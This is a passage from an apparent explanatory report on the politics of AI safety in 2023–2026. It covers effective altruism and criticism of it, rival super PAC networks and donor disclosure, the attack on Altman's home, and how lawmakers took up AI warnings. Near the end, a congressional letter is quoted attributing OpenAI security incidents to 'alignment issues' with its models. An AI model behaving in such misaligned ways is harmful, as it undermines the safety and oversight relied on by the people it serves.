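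In estimates published in 2023, Christiano put the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46 per cent, but the chance that most people would die in that period at 20 per cent. He also helped develop the method of training models on human feedback that chatbot companies now use. Raimondo named him the institute's head of AI safety in April 2024.

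The complaints about haste and about his beliefs need different evidence. Personnel records could show whether officials bypassed the usual hiring rules. His beliefs were relevant because he would help to judge whether models were dangerous. Someone who expects danger may read an unclear test result as a bad sign, while someone who thinks extinction is science fiction may dismiss the same result too easily. The institute could reduce both kinds of bias by publishing its methods and letting other researchers repeat its tests.

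The Daily Beast relied on weaker links elsewhere in the same article. Citing in part his years on LessWrong, the rationalist community's main forum, it suggested that Edouard Harris, who co-wrote a report on AI for the State Department, shared many of the EA movement's views. Harris had denied being an effective altruist. Mark Beall, then head of Gladstone AI, which produced the report, had told VentureBeat that the company took no philanthropic money and that defence officials had worked on AI safety long before effective altruists arrived in Washington.

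### The claim of a coordinated slowdown campaign

The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, drew a much larger conclusion from such links in October 2026. It said it had investigated evidence of a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. According to the newspaper, they exploited the Hugging Face break-in, *Pacing the Frontier* and Coxon's resignation one after another, preparing the way for Amodei's September essay.

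Some of the links are on record. Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise the letter. Steven Adler, one of Guidelight's leaders, gave $10,000 to the Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports candidates who want stricter AI rules. Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026), a tracker page that uses campaign finance data from the Federal Election Commission, lists the gift.

Other claims don't hold up so well.

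- The newspaper says the letter called on the government to slow down AI development. The letter asked only for help in developing the means to do so.
- It says Jaan Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute, but Max Tegmark chairs it.
- It says that Anthropic is the main funder of Public First, the group behind the super PAC that Adler supported. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that Anthropic had given $20 million, a quarter of the total. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* says half, without explaining the difference.
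- It says two congressmen who introduced AI bills after the break-in, Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, had taken donations from Anthropic. Federal law forbids companies to give to candidates from their own funds, so such money has to come from employees or from a committee they fund.

Lieu introduced his bill two days after the break-in was disclosed, and he gave the break-in as his reason. In 2024 both men had doubted the case for strict rules on advanced AI. The break-in could have changed their minds even without donations.

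The newspaper's best evidence of planning concerns Coxon. It reports that The Wall Street Journal published an interview with him 18 minutes before he announced his resignation online, from an account that was less than a week old and had no followers. Three people, including Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, and Kokotajlo, reportedly shared the announcement within 15 minutes. If these times are right, Coxon arranged publicity in advance and may have told some allies, as people who resign in protest often do. This timing doesn't connect him to Amodei, whose company he had just accused of gambling with everyone's lives.

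Much of the remaining evidence consists of old jobs, forum accounts, marriages, past relationships and shared flats. The newspaper says, for example, that all three people who wrote the outside report on the break-in had ties to EA. But effective altruists have funded so much AI safety work that such ties are common. If 70 per cent of qualified investigators have them, and OpenAI picked three without considering this, the chance that all three had ties would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. If someone deliberately picked insiders, it would be close to 100 per cent. Finding three insiders roughly triples the odds that the choice was deliberate. A reader who started out thinking a deliberate choice was 5 per cent likely should move to about 13 per cent, which is well short of proof.

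The stronger objection to shared funding is that investigators from one small circle may make the same mistakes. A second team with different backers would have made the report on the break-in more convincing. But shared funding doesn't show that people are following a plan. To show that, the newspaper would need messages, shared drafts or grants that required particular actions. The movement's public quarrels also count against a single plan. In November Tegmark and the Center for AI Safety attacked Anthropic just before it sold shares to the public. OpenAI would presumably have been a target of the plot, yet it said it had helped to shape the wording of *Pacing the Frontier*.

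### The backlash and its backers

Advocates have made a similar accusation against their critics. Tyler Johnston (2026) says in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that people tied to the AI industry and the White House drove much of the criticism that followed Coxon's resignation. Johnston founded the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns for AI companies to keep their safety promises, so he has a side in the dispute too.

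He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts on X and identify dozens of accounts spreading the criticism. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, such as calling EA a "doomer cult", linking AI safety to the left and criticising METR. All nine rose sharply after Coxon resigned. Some of the most active accounts were tied to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, to the White House or to Leading the Future, a super PAC that the firm funds.

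The affiliations are useful to readers, but the evidence of coordination has the same weakness as The Stanford Review's. Critics would have posted more after the biggest AI story of the year even if nobody had organised them. Johnston chose accounts because they were spreading the criticism, so his sample can't show what share of the criticism came from people with industry ties. He also found heavy posting by commentators with no known ties, including a few on the left. His suspicion that some tabloid articles "may have been planted" would need evidence from the newspapers or the people who supplied the stories.

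In 2025, while fighting a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed documents from several nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode and Johnston's Midas Project. It was looking for hidden backers. Calvin said a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to his home, and that OpenAI wanted his private messages about SB 53, the California transparency law.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a legal brief supporting Musk's side on a central issue, and that it was reasonable to ask who was paying for the group's work. Both nonprofits said Musk did not fund them. Musk had at least an indirect link to Encode, because he gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in 2015 and the institute also supports Encode, according to The Stanford Review. But a gift to another organisation ten years earlier is poor evidence that Musk directed Encode's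 work.

A subpoena can uncover private messages that journalists can't get, so it tests for coordination better than a chart of friendships does. It can also heavily burden a small group with few lawyers. OpenAI had a plausible reason to ask about Musk's money and involvement in the case, but a much weaker reason to ask for messages about a state law. People may stop talking to a campaign group if they expect the company it criticises to read what they write.

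### The two super PAC networks

Both sides also spent heavily on the November 2026 congressional elections. Leading the Future wants one light set of federal rules to replace stricter state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards. Each group's lead committee funds one super PAC for Democrats and another for Republicans.

The table gives their spending for or against congressional candidates. All the figures except American Mission's come from FEC data to 1 December, as reported in Transformer's *Think Big*, *Building the Future*, *Defending Our Values PAC* and the Jobs and Democracy page (all 2026). American Mission's figure runs to 22 November and comes from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. The election results are from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, published within days of the vote.

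| | Leading the Future network | Public First network |
|---|---|---|
| Super PAC for Democratic races | Think Big, $18.8 million | Jobs and Democracy PAC, $18.5 million |
| Super PAC for Republican races | American Mission, $16.3 million | Defending Our Values PAC, $7.9 million |
| Other super PAC | Building the Future, $2.5 million | None |
| Total | $37.6 million | $26.4 million |
| Largest item | $8.2 million against Alex Bores | $15.0 million for Alex Bores |
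| Backed candidates who won | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

The groups' total spending was higher. According to NDTV Profit, Public First put its own spending at more than $63 million, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Some of the difference probably went to state elections and to advertisements that praise a politician or discuss an issue without telling people how to vote. Leading the Future spent more on congressional candidates, but Public First may have spent more overall. Musk alone spent more than $445 million on the elections.

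Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway. Its biggest target was Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety law and lost a Democratic primary in June by about 39 per cent to 35. But Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* points out that he was always the underdog, and that Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, spent at least $10 million supporting his opponent, Micah Lasher. Bores lost even though Public First's network spent nearly twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future's spent opposing him. Lasher said in his victory speech that he wouldn't take his cues from either side.

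The result isn't much evidence of voters' views on AI, either. Many of the advertisements in other races never mentioned AI. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) describes one that quoted Trump's praise of a Republican congresswoman and another about a Democrat who stood up to drug companies. The winners didn't always do what their backers wanted. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he supported state AI rules that its funders opposed. Its network also spent $5.2 million on the Republican Darline Graham, who lost a Senate race in South Carolina.

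A group that wants to prevent new laws needs fewer allies than one that wants to pass them. A bill has to get through both houses of Congress and avoid a veto, so opponents can stop it at several points. The same money may therefore achieve more for Leading the Future than for Public First.

### Who paid for the advertisements

The industry's network has been more open on this point. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), its official filing for August to December 2025, shows receipts of $50.3 million. Andreessen Horowitz gave $25 million, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna gave $12.5 million each, and almost all the rest was bank interest and $100,000 from Perplex AI. Transformer's *Leading the Future* (2026) reports that the total had risen to $75.5 million by the end of March 2026, after Andreessen Horowitz's two founders gave another $25 million.

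The group has also claimed a larger total, telling NOTUS that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. FEC data show that its two affiliated super PACs received $10.75 million that year, but $10 million came from Leading the Future itself. That leaves about $74 million of the claimed total outside these filings. The claimed total included money raised by nonprofits, which don't have to name their donors, and possibly money that donors had promised but not yet paid.

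Most of Public First's election money came through Public First Action, a nonprofit that keeps its donors private, so the public can't tell from the filings who originally gave the money. Transformer's tracker pages, including *Public First* (2026), show that the nonprofit gave the network's three super PACs about $24 million by 30 September, roughly four-fifths of what they raised from outside the network. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* called this secrecy ironic, since the group wants AI companies to be more open.

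Many news reports assumed the money came from Anthropic. Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections* found that the company had barred Public First Action from using its $20 million to influence federal elections. Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action had corrected the reports, and the impression of a rich backer probably helped Public First. The restriction is also less strict than it sounds, because Anthropic's gift could pay for research and issue advertising, leaving more of the other donors' money for elections. Anthropic's employees could also give directly, and six of them, including Amodei, provided $3.2 million of the $4.9 million that the Public First super PAC raised.

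OpenAI similarly says it stayed out of the elections and that the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity. But the Los Angeles Times reports that OpenAI's global policy chief helped to conceive Leading the Future. NDTV Profit reports that Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million after many OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores.

### What disclosure would answer

Stricter disclosure rules could settle several of these disputes. If Public First Action and Leading the Future's nonprofit had to name their large donors, voters could see how much of the money came from people with a stake in AI companies. If congressional offices published who paid each fellow, including the original donor, reporters could check whether that donor had an interest in the bills the office was working on. David Skaggs, a former board chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics, has called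 for full disclosure of where fellows come from. Stretton's proposal to keep fellows off issues that interest their funders is stricter, and would rule out most AI fellowships funded by donors with views about AI.

Donors also have to be disclosed in time for voters to take them into account. Building the Future began advertising in mid-October. South Carolina voters could see that it supported Graham, but its filings, which ran to the end of September, listed no donors. A rule requiring new super PACs to name their donors within a day or two of buying advertisements would fix this.

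Disclosing funding wouldn't show whether money changed anyone's views. A researcher may have worried about extinction for ten years before a donor funded her, and a senator may have opposed licensing before Leading the Future supported him. Disclosure also wouldn't reveal coordination between friends who don't pay each other, which is much of what The Stanford Review alleges. And lawmakers couldn't use a complete list of donors to judge whether a model is dangerous, since a claim's source of funding doesn't make it false.

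Naming donors can also discourage them from giving, especially to groups that criticise powerful companies. A disclosure threshold would reduce this problem. For example, if a nonprofit had to name only people who gave more than $100,000 towards election spending, smaller donors could stay private while voters learned who had paid for most of the advertisements.

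## Effective altruism, "doomers" and objections to the movement's culture

Effective altruism lost its most famous donor in November 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed. Bankman-Fried had gone into finance to give his earnings away, and FTX had made him a billionaire. His charitable fund had promised large sums to AI safety and other causes, and its staff resigned. A jury later convicted him of fraud, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison, as Yáñez-Richards of the Spanish news agency EFE recalls. According to AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), the movement had grown steadily until the collapse and then had several difficult years.

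Although Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud is not evidence about AI, it gave critics reason to ask why the movement's leaders had trusted him, and whether a philosophy of doing the most good had helped him excuse what he did.

A year later, on 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all his employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Two of the four directors who removed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to EA, so many commentators described the episode as a failed coup by people who feared AI. The evidence for that is mixed. According to OpenAI's summary of a later review by a law firm it hired, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. Toner has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety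 processes, which would make safety part of the reason for the distrust.

Critics concluded that effective altruists would wreck a company on principle, while advocates concluded that a board with the legal power to restrain an AI company couldn't use that power once staff and investors objected.

### The campaign of September 2026

Trump's officials attacked EA within days of Amodei's September essay. Peter Singer thinks the first public attempt to connect the essay to EA came on 15 September (*La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, a column published in Spanish). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said on Fox News that the call to slow down came from a deeply rooted, "pretty dystopian" ideology. The Pentagon also posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" with a picture of Trump saluting. *How ‘Effective Altruism’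 went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric".

The Pentagon was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which in February had refused to lift its restrictions on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that work without human intervention. Singer suspects this dispute is why officials singled out Anthropic and Amodei, even though Altman, Hassabis and Musk had broadly agreed with the essay.

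The following week, a memo began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026) report in *Scoop* that its author was an outside political adviser to Trump. The memo claimed that EA "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". It named Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, among the people who had built the movement's network. It also brought up abortion, veganism, rights for digital minds and Bankman-Fried, but didn't directly tie any of them to Amodei.

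The memo had some basis, since Amodei moved in EA circles in the movement's early years and Daniela's husband, Karnofsky, is one of its leading figures. But Amodei denies being a member, and Daniela said in 2025 that she didn't identify with the term.

Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the data company Palantir, compared concern about AI safety to Marxism-Leninism, according to Yáñez-Richards. Lenin's vanguard claimed special knowledge of the inevitable course of history, and Sankar said the new vanguard of AI safety advocates claims special knowledge of humanity's probable future. He thought both concluded that a few enlightened people must restrict everyone else for their own good.

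The left has its own objections to effective altruism. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. This objection has little in common with the memo's, which is that EA cares too much about foreigners. A Democratic donor with money in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous".

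### The "doomer" label

Before it was applied to AI, "doomer" meant someone who expected oil shortages or climate change to bring down civilisation. The label implies that a forecast comes from the forecaster's temperament, so critics can dismiss it without examining his reasons. C. S. Lewis used the name Bulverism for this habit of assuming that someone is wrong and explaining why he holds his belief, instead of showing that it is false.

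The label "doomer" also groups together people who want opposite things. Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing* (2026) applies it both to Anthropic and to the campaigners who attacked Anthropic in *The MisAnthropic Statement*, though it concedes that Anthropic wants to win the race and the campaigners want to stop it. The label fits Amodei poorly, since he thinks careful developers can make the risks very small. Singer says he has never been a doomer and has often complained that some effective altruists pay too much attention to extinction, but the memo still presented him as the movement's philosophical inspiration.

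Much of the ridicule is about personal oddity. A senior official told Curi and Caputo that Amodei was "a little too weird" for Trump. The television comedy *Saturday Night Live* portrayed Amodei as barely able to finish a sentence without saying that AI would kill everyone, according to Ya Libnan's *AI’s man of the moment* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article. Some effective altruists do work on shrimp welfare, because people farm shrimp in enormous numbers, but people can worry that a company can't control its models without caring about shrimp. *The Economist*, in a leader reprinted as Hindustan Times' *Effective altruism is this century’s biggest idea*, wrote that critics of AI doomerism find it easier to "play the nerd than the ball".

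A movement's strange conclusions could still be a reason to doubt its judgement. The best test of that judgement is the movement's record. The Economist was impressed that effective altruists had repeatedly predicted AI's rapid progress, and added that many recent incidents resemble scenarios described on their blogs years ago. This evidence is weaker than it seems because people remember the predictions that came true. A fair test would also count the blogs' predictions that failed.

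### The charge of being a cult

The *New York Post* called EA a "wacky cult", and the charge was still current in November, when Wilcox called its worldview "insular and dysfunctional". A cult in the ordinary sense has a leader members can't question, cuts them off from outsiders and makes it hard to leave. EA fits this description badly, because it has no leader or official spokesperson, and Singer, who did most to inspire it, criticises its priorities in newspapers. *The Economist* thought the charge "too crude". Anthropic may fit a little better, since Ya Libnan reports that some people inside and outside the company have compared Amodei's leadership to a religious leader's.

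The most detailed version of the charge is about recruitment. *Investigation*, published by the conservative student magazine the Harvard Salient, says that EA organisations pay recent graduates to recruit students on campus, and that converts get preference for jobs, including at government AI bodies. Churches, political parties and banks also recruit at universities. The magazine alleges that organisers pretend to be undergraduates, which would be deceptive, but persuading students of an ethical theory is not indoctrination.

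The point about jobs is more serious, because someone whose salary, friends and career prospects all depend on one community has a reason to keep doubts private. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) study a related problem in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*. An epistemic culture is a group's shared way of producing knowledge and deciding what to believe. They argue that four parts of the field reinforce one another: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. For example, a forum post might prompt a forecast, a donor might cite the forecast when paying for research, and the researchers might then discuss their results on the same forum. An early mistake could survive this process even if everyone involved is honest.

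Some insiders agree. When 17 prominent AI safety experts were surveyed in 2024 about their community's mistakes, their main complaints were "overly theoretical argumentation" and "being too insular", according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*. The sample is small, but the experts had little to gain from criticizing their own community.

### Who the members are

The usual figures on EA's demographics come from a 2024 survey of about 1,850 people who identified with the movement. Forlini reports that 68.8 per cent were male, 75 per cent were white and about 70 per cent leaned left, with an average age of 32.4. People chose whether to answer, so the movement as a whole may look somewhat different. The survey also doesn't describe AI safety advocates, many of whom have never belonged to EA. But Transformer reported that the demonstrators at a March 2026 protest in San Francisco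 against the AI race were also mostly men and nearly all white.

These figures matter mainly because a group of young graduates may overlook harms that mostly affect other people. The movement isn't very different from the people it lobbies, since about seven in ten members of Congress are also men. The movement's politics may be a bigger handicap in a Washington run by Republicans, although a former Biden official told Politico that "on the left they think EAs are the devil".

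Transformer argues that the movement should recruit ordinary people by taking up their worries about jobs, surveillance and cyberattacks. It says that safety advocates have long resisted this because they fear new laws would address those issues instead of extinction. There is as little evidence for this fear as for the opposite claim, that talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

Singer uses the same survey to defend the movement. He says 61 per cent of respondents would spend its resources on relieving the present suffering of people and animals, and only 35 per cent on long-term causes, which then included AI safety. He accepts that opinion has since shifted towards AI. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP that AI safety now gets the most emphasis, but that global health and development have received much more money for many years.

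Both men are defending their own movement, but even if they are right that EA is mostly about other things, AI safety could still depend on EA. For example, if effective altruists gave away $1 billion a year, including $150 million to AI safety, and everyone else gave the field $50 million, only 15 per cent of EA's money would go to AI safety, but EA would provide 75 per cent of the field's donations.

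### Family, nation and arithmetic

The memo's line about foreigners and families is a crude version of an old objection to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best total consequences for everyone. *The Economist* made the objection more carefully, saying that effective altruists treat ethics as an optimisation problem and so play down duties such as keeping promises and looking after one's family.

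Singer's figures show how demanding impartiality can be. He reports that donors have given more than $2.6 billion to charities recommended by GiveWell, which expects this to save more than 340,000 lives, or about $7,600 a life. A parent who spends $7,600 on a daughter's university fees could have saved a stranger's child instead, and a strict utilitarian would struggle to explain why she shouldn't have. In practice the movement asks for much less, a pledge of a tenth of income, and the parent can spend the rest as she likes.

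Suppose 10 billion people each have a life worth 100 units of well-being, for a total of 1 trillion. A world of 2 trillion people with lives worth one unit each has a total of 2 trillion, so anyone who judges worlds only by total well-being must prefer it, although those lives are barely worth living. *The Economist* says that an argument with an intolerable conclusion must contain a hidden mistake, and complains that effective altruists tend to enjoy such conclusions when they should be looking for the mistake.

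Bankman-Fried applied this kind of reasoning even to extreme risks. In 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen offered him an imaginary bet with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried said, with some caveats, that he would take the bet repeatedly. Each bet raises the expected amount of good by 2 per cent. After ten bets, the expected amount has risen by about 22 per cent, but the chance that anything still exists is 0.51 to the tenth power, or roughly 1 in 840.

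The example supports the critics' view that maximising expected good can be reckless. But AI safety advocates oppose this kind of gamble and accuse the AI companies of taking one. Many effective altruists would refuse the bet, either because they reject pure maximising or because they give special weight to avoiding extinction.

The argument for acting early also doesn't require valuing foreigners and citizens equally. Even if a nationalist counts only the roughly 340 million people in the United States, lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save an expected 3.4 million lives. A nationalist and a utilitarian might both doubt that a particular law would lower the risk that much.

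### The TESCREAL critique

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that effective altruism and six other movements share members, money and a dream of utopia, and that all seven descend from eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are futurist movements that hope technology will transform human beings, bring about superintelligence or carry us into space. One link to eugenics is the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" and was president of Britain's Eugenics Society.

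In their view, the people racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most things people can, and the people warning about it belong to the same tradition. Both groups expect AGI to determine whether humanity reaches paradise, so they treat it as the most important subject in the world.

This is useful history because it helps explain why the companies and their critics so often come from the same social circle. But using it as an objection to the advocates' argument risks the genetic fallacy, since Huxley's beliefs don't affect whether a developer can control an AI. The bundle is also broad enough to cover both Soares and the companies he wants to stop, so it can't explain why they disagree about whether to build the technology.

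Gebru and Torres also make an engineering argument that doesn't depend on the movement's intellectual origins. Engineers test a bridge or a drug against a stated purpose, but a system meant to do everything has no such purpose, so nobody can list the tests it must pass. Gebru and Torres conclude that developers should build systems for well-defined tasks. Many AI safety advocates would accept much of this, because it resembles their own complaint that developers can't check which goals a model has.

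### Rule by unelected experts

Sankar's charge is partly about power, as is Dossier's. Dossier wrote in September that Americans would need permission from an "unaccountable group of supposed experts" to build things. Some proposals would give a few people great authority. Dossier's November article points out that MIRI has drafted an international agreement to move AI chips into declared, monitored facilities and to restrict some research. Andrea Miotti, the founder of ControlAI, has proposed an international consortium that would run the world's only AGI project. Supporters of these plans should be able to say who would appoint the people in charge and who could dismiss them.

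But the comparison with Lenin fails because Lenin's party took power by force and banned its opponents, whereas the advocates have to persuade elected legislators, who can refuse or repeal what they ask for. Polls also suggest that most Americans want AI development to slow down, so it is odd to describe a slowdown as imposed on them by a small sect. And without new laws, the decisions stay with company executives, who are also unelected. Sankar's company sells AI software to governments and armed forces, so he has a commercial interest in the outcome. Attacking him as biased would be as fair as his own attack on the advocates, but neither would do much to settle the dispute.

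The movement has made the charge easier to believe by working in private. EA donors paid the salaries of some policy staff, and Transformer reports that researchers long preferred closed meetings with policymakers to public campaigns because publicity might start a race to build superintelligence. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* brought their fears about AI to a wide audience and became one of the inspirations for OpenAI. Secrecy may have been sensible then, but it is a poor way to win public trust in a law that would restrict an entire industry.

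*The Economist* called the movement "admirable, but dangerous", and worried most about effective altruists inside the companies. They helped to start OpenAI and Anthropic in the belief that people who understood the danger should control the technology. They probably sped up its development by adding competitors. The magazine fears that many of them now think nobody else can be trusted with AI, and that a small group can pursue one mistaken objective just as a machine can. This is a good reason to distrust Anthropic's judgement of itself and to support audits, outside evaluators and laws that bind the company, which most advocates already want.

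### The attack on Altman's home

Before dawn on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. It set fire to a gate but injured nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building and kill the people inside. Authorities said he was carrying a document that discussed "our impending extinction" and contained threats against Altman, according to Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). He pleaded not guilty to attempted murder. In July his lawyer said he had been in acute psychosis, and a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

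Some commentators called him a PauseAI activist. PauseAI said in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that he had joined its public Discord chat server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators had warned him about one they found ambiguous. The group said he had never held a role, joined a campaign or attended an event. It condemned the attack and banned him. In *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), the Fortune reporter Sharon Goldman reported that Stop AI, a separate group, also condemned the violence and said he had never been a member. The Future of Life Institute, in *FLI CEO’s statement on the attack against Sam Altman’s home* (2026), called the attack "despicable and utterly indefensible".

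One man's alleged crime doesn't show how often people who fear AI become violent, and his lawyer's account of his mental health makes him even less representative of them. Hostility to Altman also extends well beyond the movement. Transformer found that AI safety people quickly condemned the attack, while many Reddit and Instagram users cheered it, much as others had celebrated the killing of a health insurance executive in 2024.

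A critic can still argue that belief in imminent extinction makes violence look reasonable, since killing one person to save billions resembles the trade-offs in utilitarian thought experiments. The usual answer is that violence wouldn't work, because OpenAI and its rivals would carry on without Altman and the public would turn against the cause. Critics sometimes cite a 2023 article in *Time* in which Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. He was describing how states might enforce an international agreement, which is a frightening proposal but different from private violence.

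PauseAI argues that peaceful groups make such attacks less likely, because they give frightened people something lawful to do and someone to urge restraint. That is plausible, and the warning to Moreno-Gama is a small example, but PauseAI offers no evidence that this effect outweighs the fear its message may cause. After the attack, Altman wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified" and asked people to tone down their rhetoric.

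### Did the attacks on the movement work?

Forlini notes that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the administration began its campaign, and asks whether officials have given EA its biggest platform ever. Robinson told AFP that people are now curious about the movement. "We're on an up right now," he said, pointing to attendance at a conference in New York in October. But he runs an organisation that depends on such enthusiasm, and people may have come because of the news about AI rather than because of the Pentagon.

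The polls can't separate these causes either. The campaign began a week after Coxon's resignation and days after Amodei's essay, and OpenAI disclosed more incidents while it ran. Public fear might have risen faster or more slowly without the attacks.

Overall figures could also hide an effect on one party. Suppose concern about AI rose by 12 points among Democrats and 4 among Republicans. Officials would appear to have failed because concern rose in both groups, but they might have prevented a larger rise among their own supporters. A survey experiment could test this more directly. Researchers would describe the same testing law to two random groups of Republicans and tell only one group that effective altruists support it. If support were lower in that group, the label would have had the effect its users want.

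The memo had a much smaller audience, and Curi and Caputo say its author wrote it with Trump in mind. If the aim was to keep Amodei away from him, it failed, since Trump personally invited Amodei to a private dinner at the White House within days of the Axios report. According to Ya Libnan, critics had disparaged Amodei to the president only hours beforehand. The campaign may have had more effect on less senior officials, such as a Republican congressional aide deciding whether to be seen with an EA-funded researcher, but nobody has published evidence about them.

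## Why some lawmakers took the warnings up

Politicians asked questions despite the ridicule. In September 2026 the Senate's Republican leader was negotiating a bill on catastrophic risk with Democrats, and House members from both parties had proposed emergency powers to shut down AI systems. Expert testimony, private briefings, that summer's incidents and worried voters could all have influenced them. The order of events helps to distinguish their effects.

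### Experts in Washington and at Bletchley Park

By 2023 AI had caused no dramatic accident, so lawmakers had to rely on what experts told them. On 16 May Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the technology could go "quite wrong" and proposed licences for the most powerful models. Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, read out Altman's 2015 warning about the threat to humanity's survival. He then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which Blumenthal called his own biggest nightmare.

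Bengio, Russell and Amodei testified before the same subcommittee in July. By September, Blumenthal and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, had published a plan for licensing AI developers.

Schumer organised nine closed meetings that autumn, the AI Insight Forums, at which senators heard from technology executives and other experts. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, complain that neither the press nor the public could assess what the executives said. They think bills on election deepfakes, privacy and high-risk systems failed partly because this secrecy left few people understanding why the bills were needed. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Open meetings might not have been enough to pass the bills, since Blumenthal held his hearings in public and his licensing plan failed too.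 Three years later Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, admitted to "a perception that we haven't done anything", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

Expert warnings had quicker results in Britain. Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May 2023, and within weeks he announced an international summit on AI safety. Before the summit, he said that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, though he told people not to lose sleep over it. The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Both the United States and China signed its declaration, which recognised that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

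His government also set up an institute to test advanced models. A prime minister can host a summit and create an institute without passing a law, whereas Blumenthal needed the votes of other senators. But neither the declaration nor the institute forced companies to do anything.

### Briefings and a book

ControlAI tried to persuade British politicians one at a time. It says it briefed more than 70 members of the UK and devolved parliaments between late 2024 and May 2025, and found that very few were up to date on the risks. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

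These figures come from the group that did the lobbying, and they don't measure how persuasive the briefings were. Politicians who agree to a meeting may already be interested, and some of the supporters may never have had a briefing. Signing a statement is also much less risky for a politician than voting for a law that the government opposes.

In the United States, the clearest reported case of persuasion is that of Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat. According to Mowshowitz's blog thezvi, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) convinced Casar that the risk of extinction was real, and so prepared him to react to the Hugging Face break-in. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the book that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everybody. Mowshowitz shares much of their alarm, so he may be inclined to give the book credit.

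Casar's conduct fits this account. He had written to OpenAI by the end of August, and on 3 September he and Bernie Sanders announced their plan for a permanent ban on superintelligence, five days before Coxon resigned. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Casar led twenty House Democrats in a letter to Altman on 29 October. They asked OpenAI not to fire staff who share safety information, and to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight existed. They also offered a diagnosis that safety researchers would recognise, writing that the company's security incidents appeared to come from "alignment issues with your models".

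Soares told Intelligencer, in an interview that Mowshowitz quotes, that lawmakers became much easier to see after Coxon's resignation. He said he used to have to fight for their attention, but when he later arranged to meet one representative in Washington, about six came through the room. They asked him "How much time do we have?" and "What do we do?"

Most of the lawmakers probably came because of the news, not because Soares persuaded them. But frightened lawmakers have to ask somebody what to do, and the answer depends on whom they ask. Soares would tell them to stop the technology from being built, while an Anthropic lobbyist would tell them to require audits.

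### What the break-in changed

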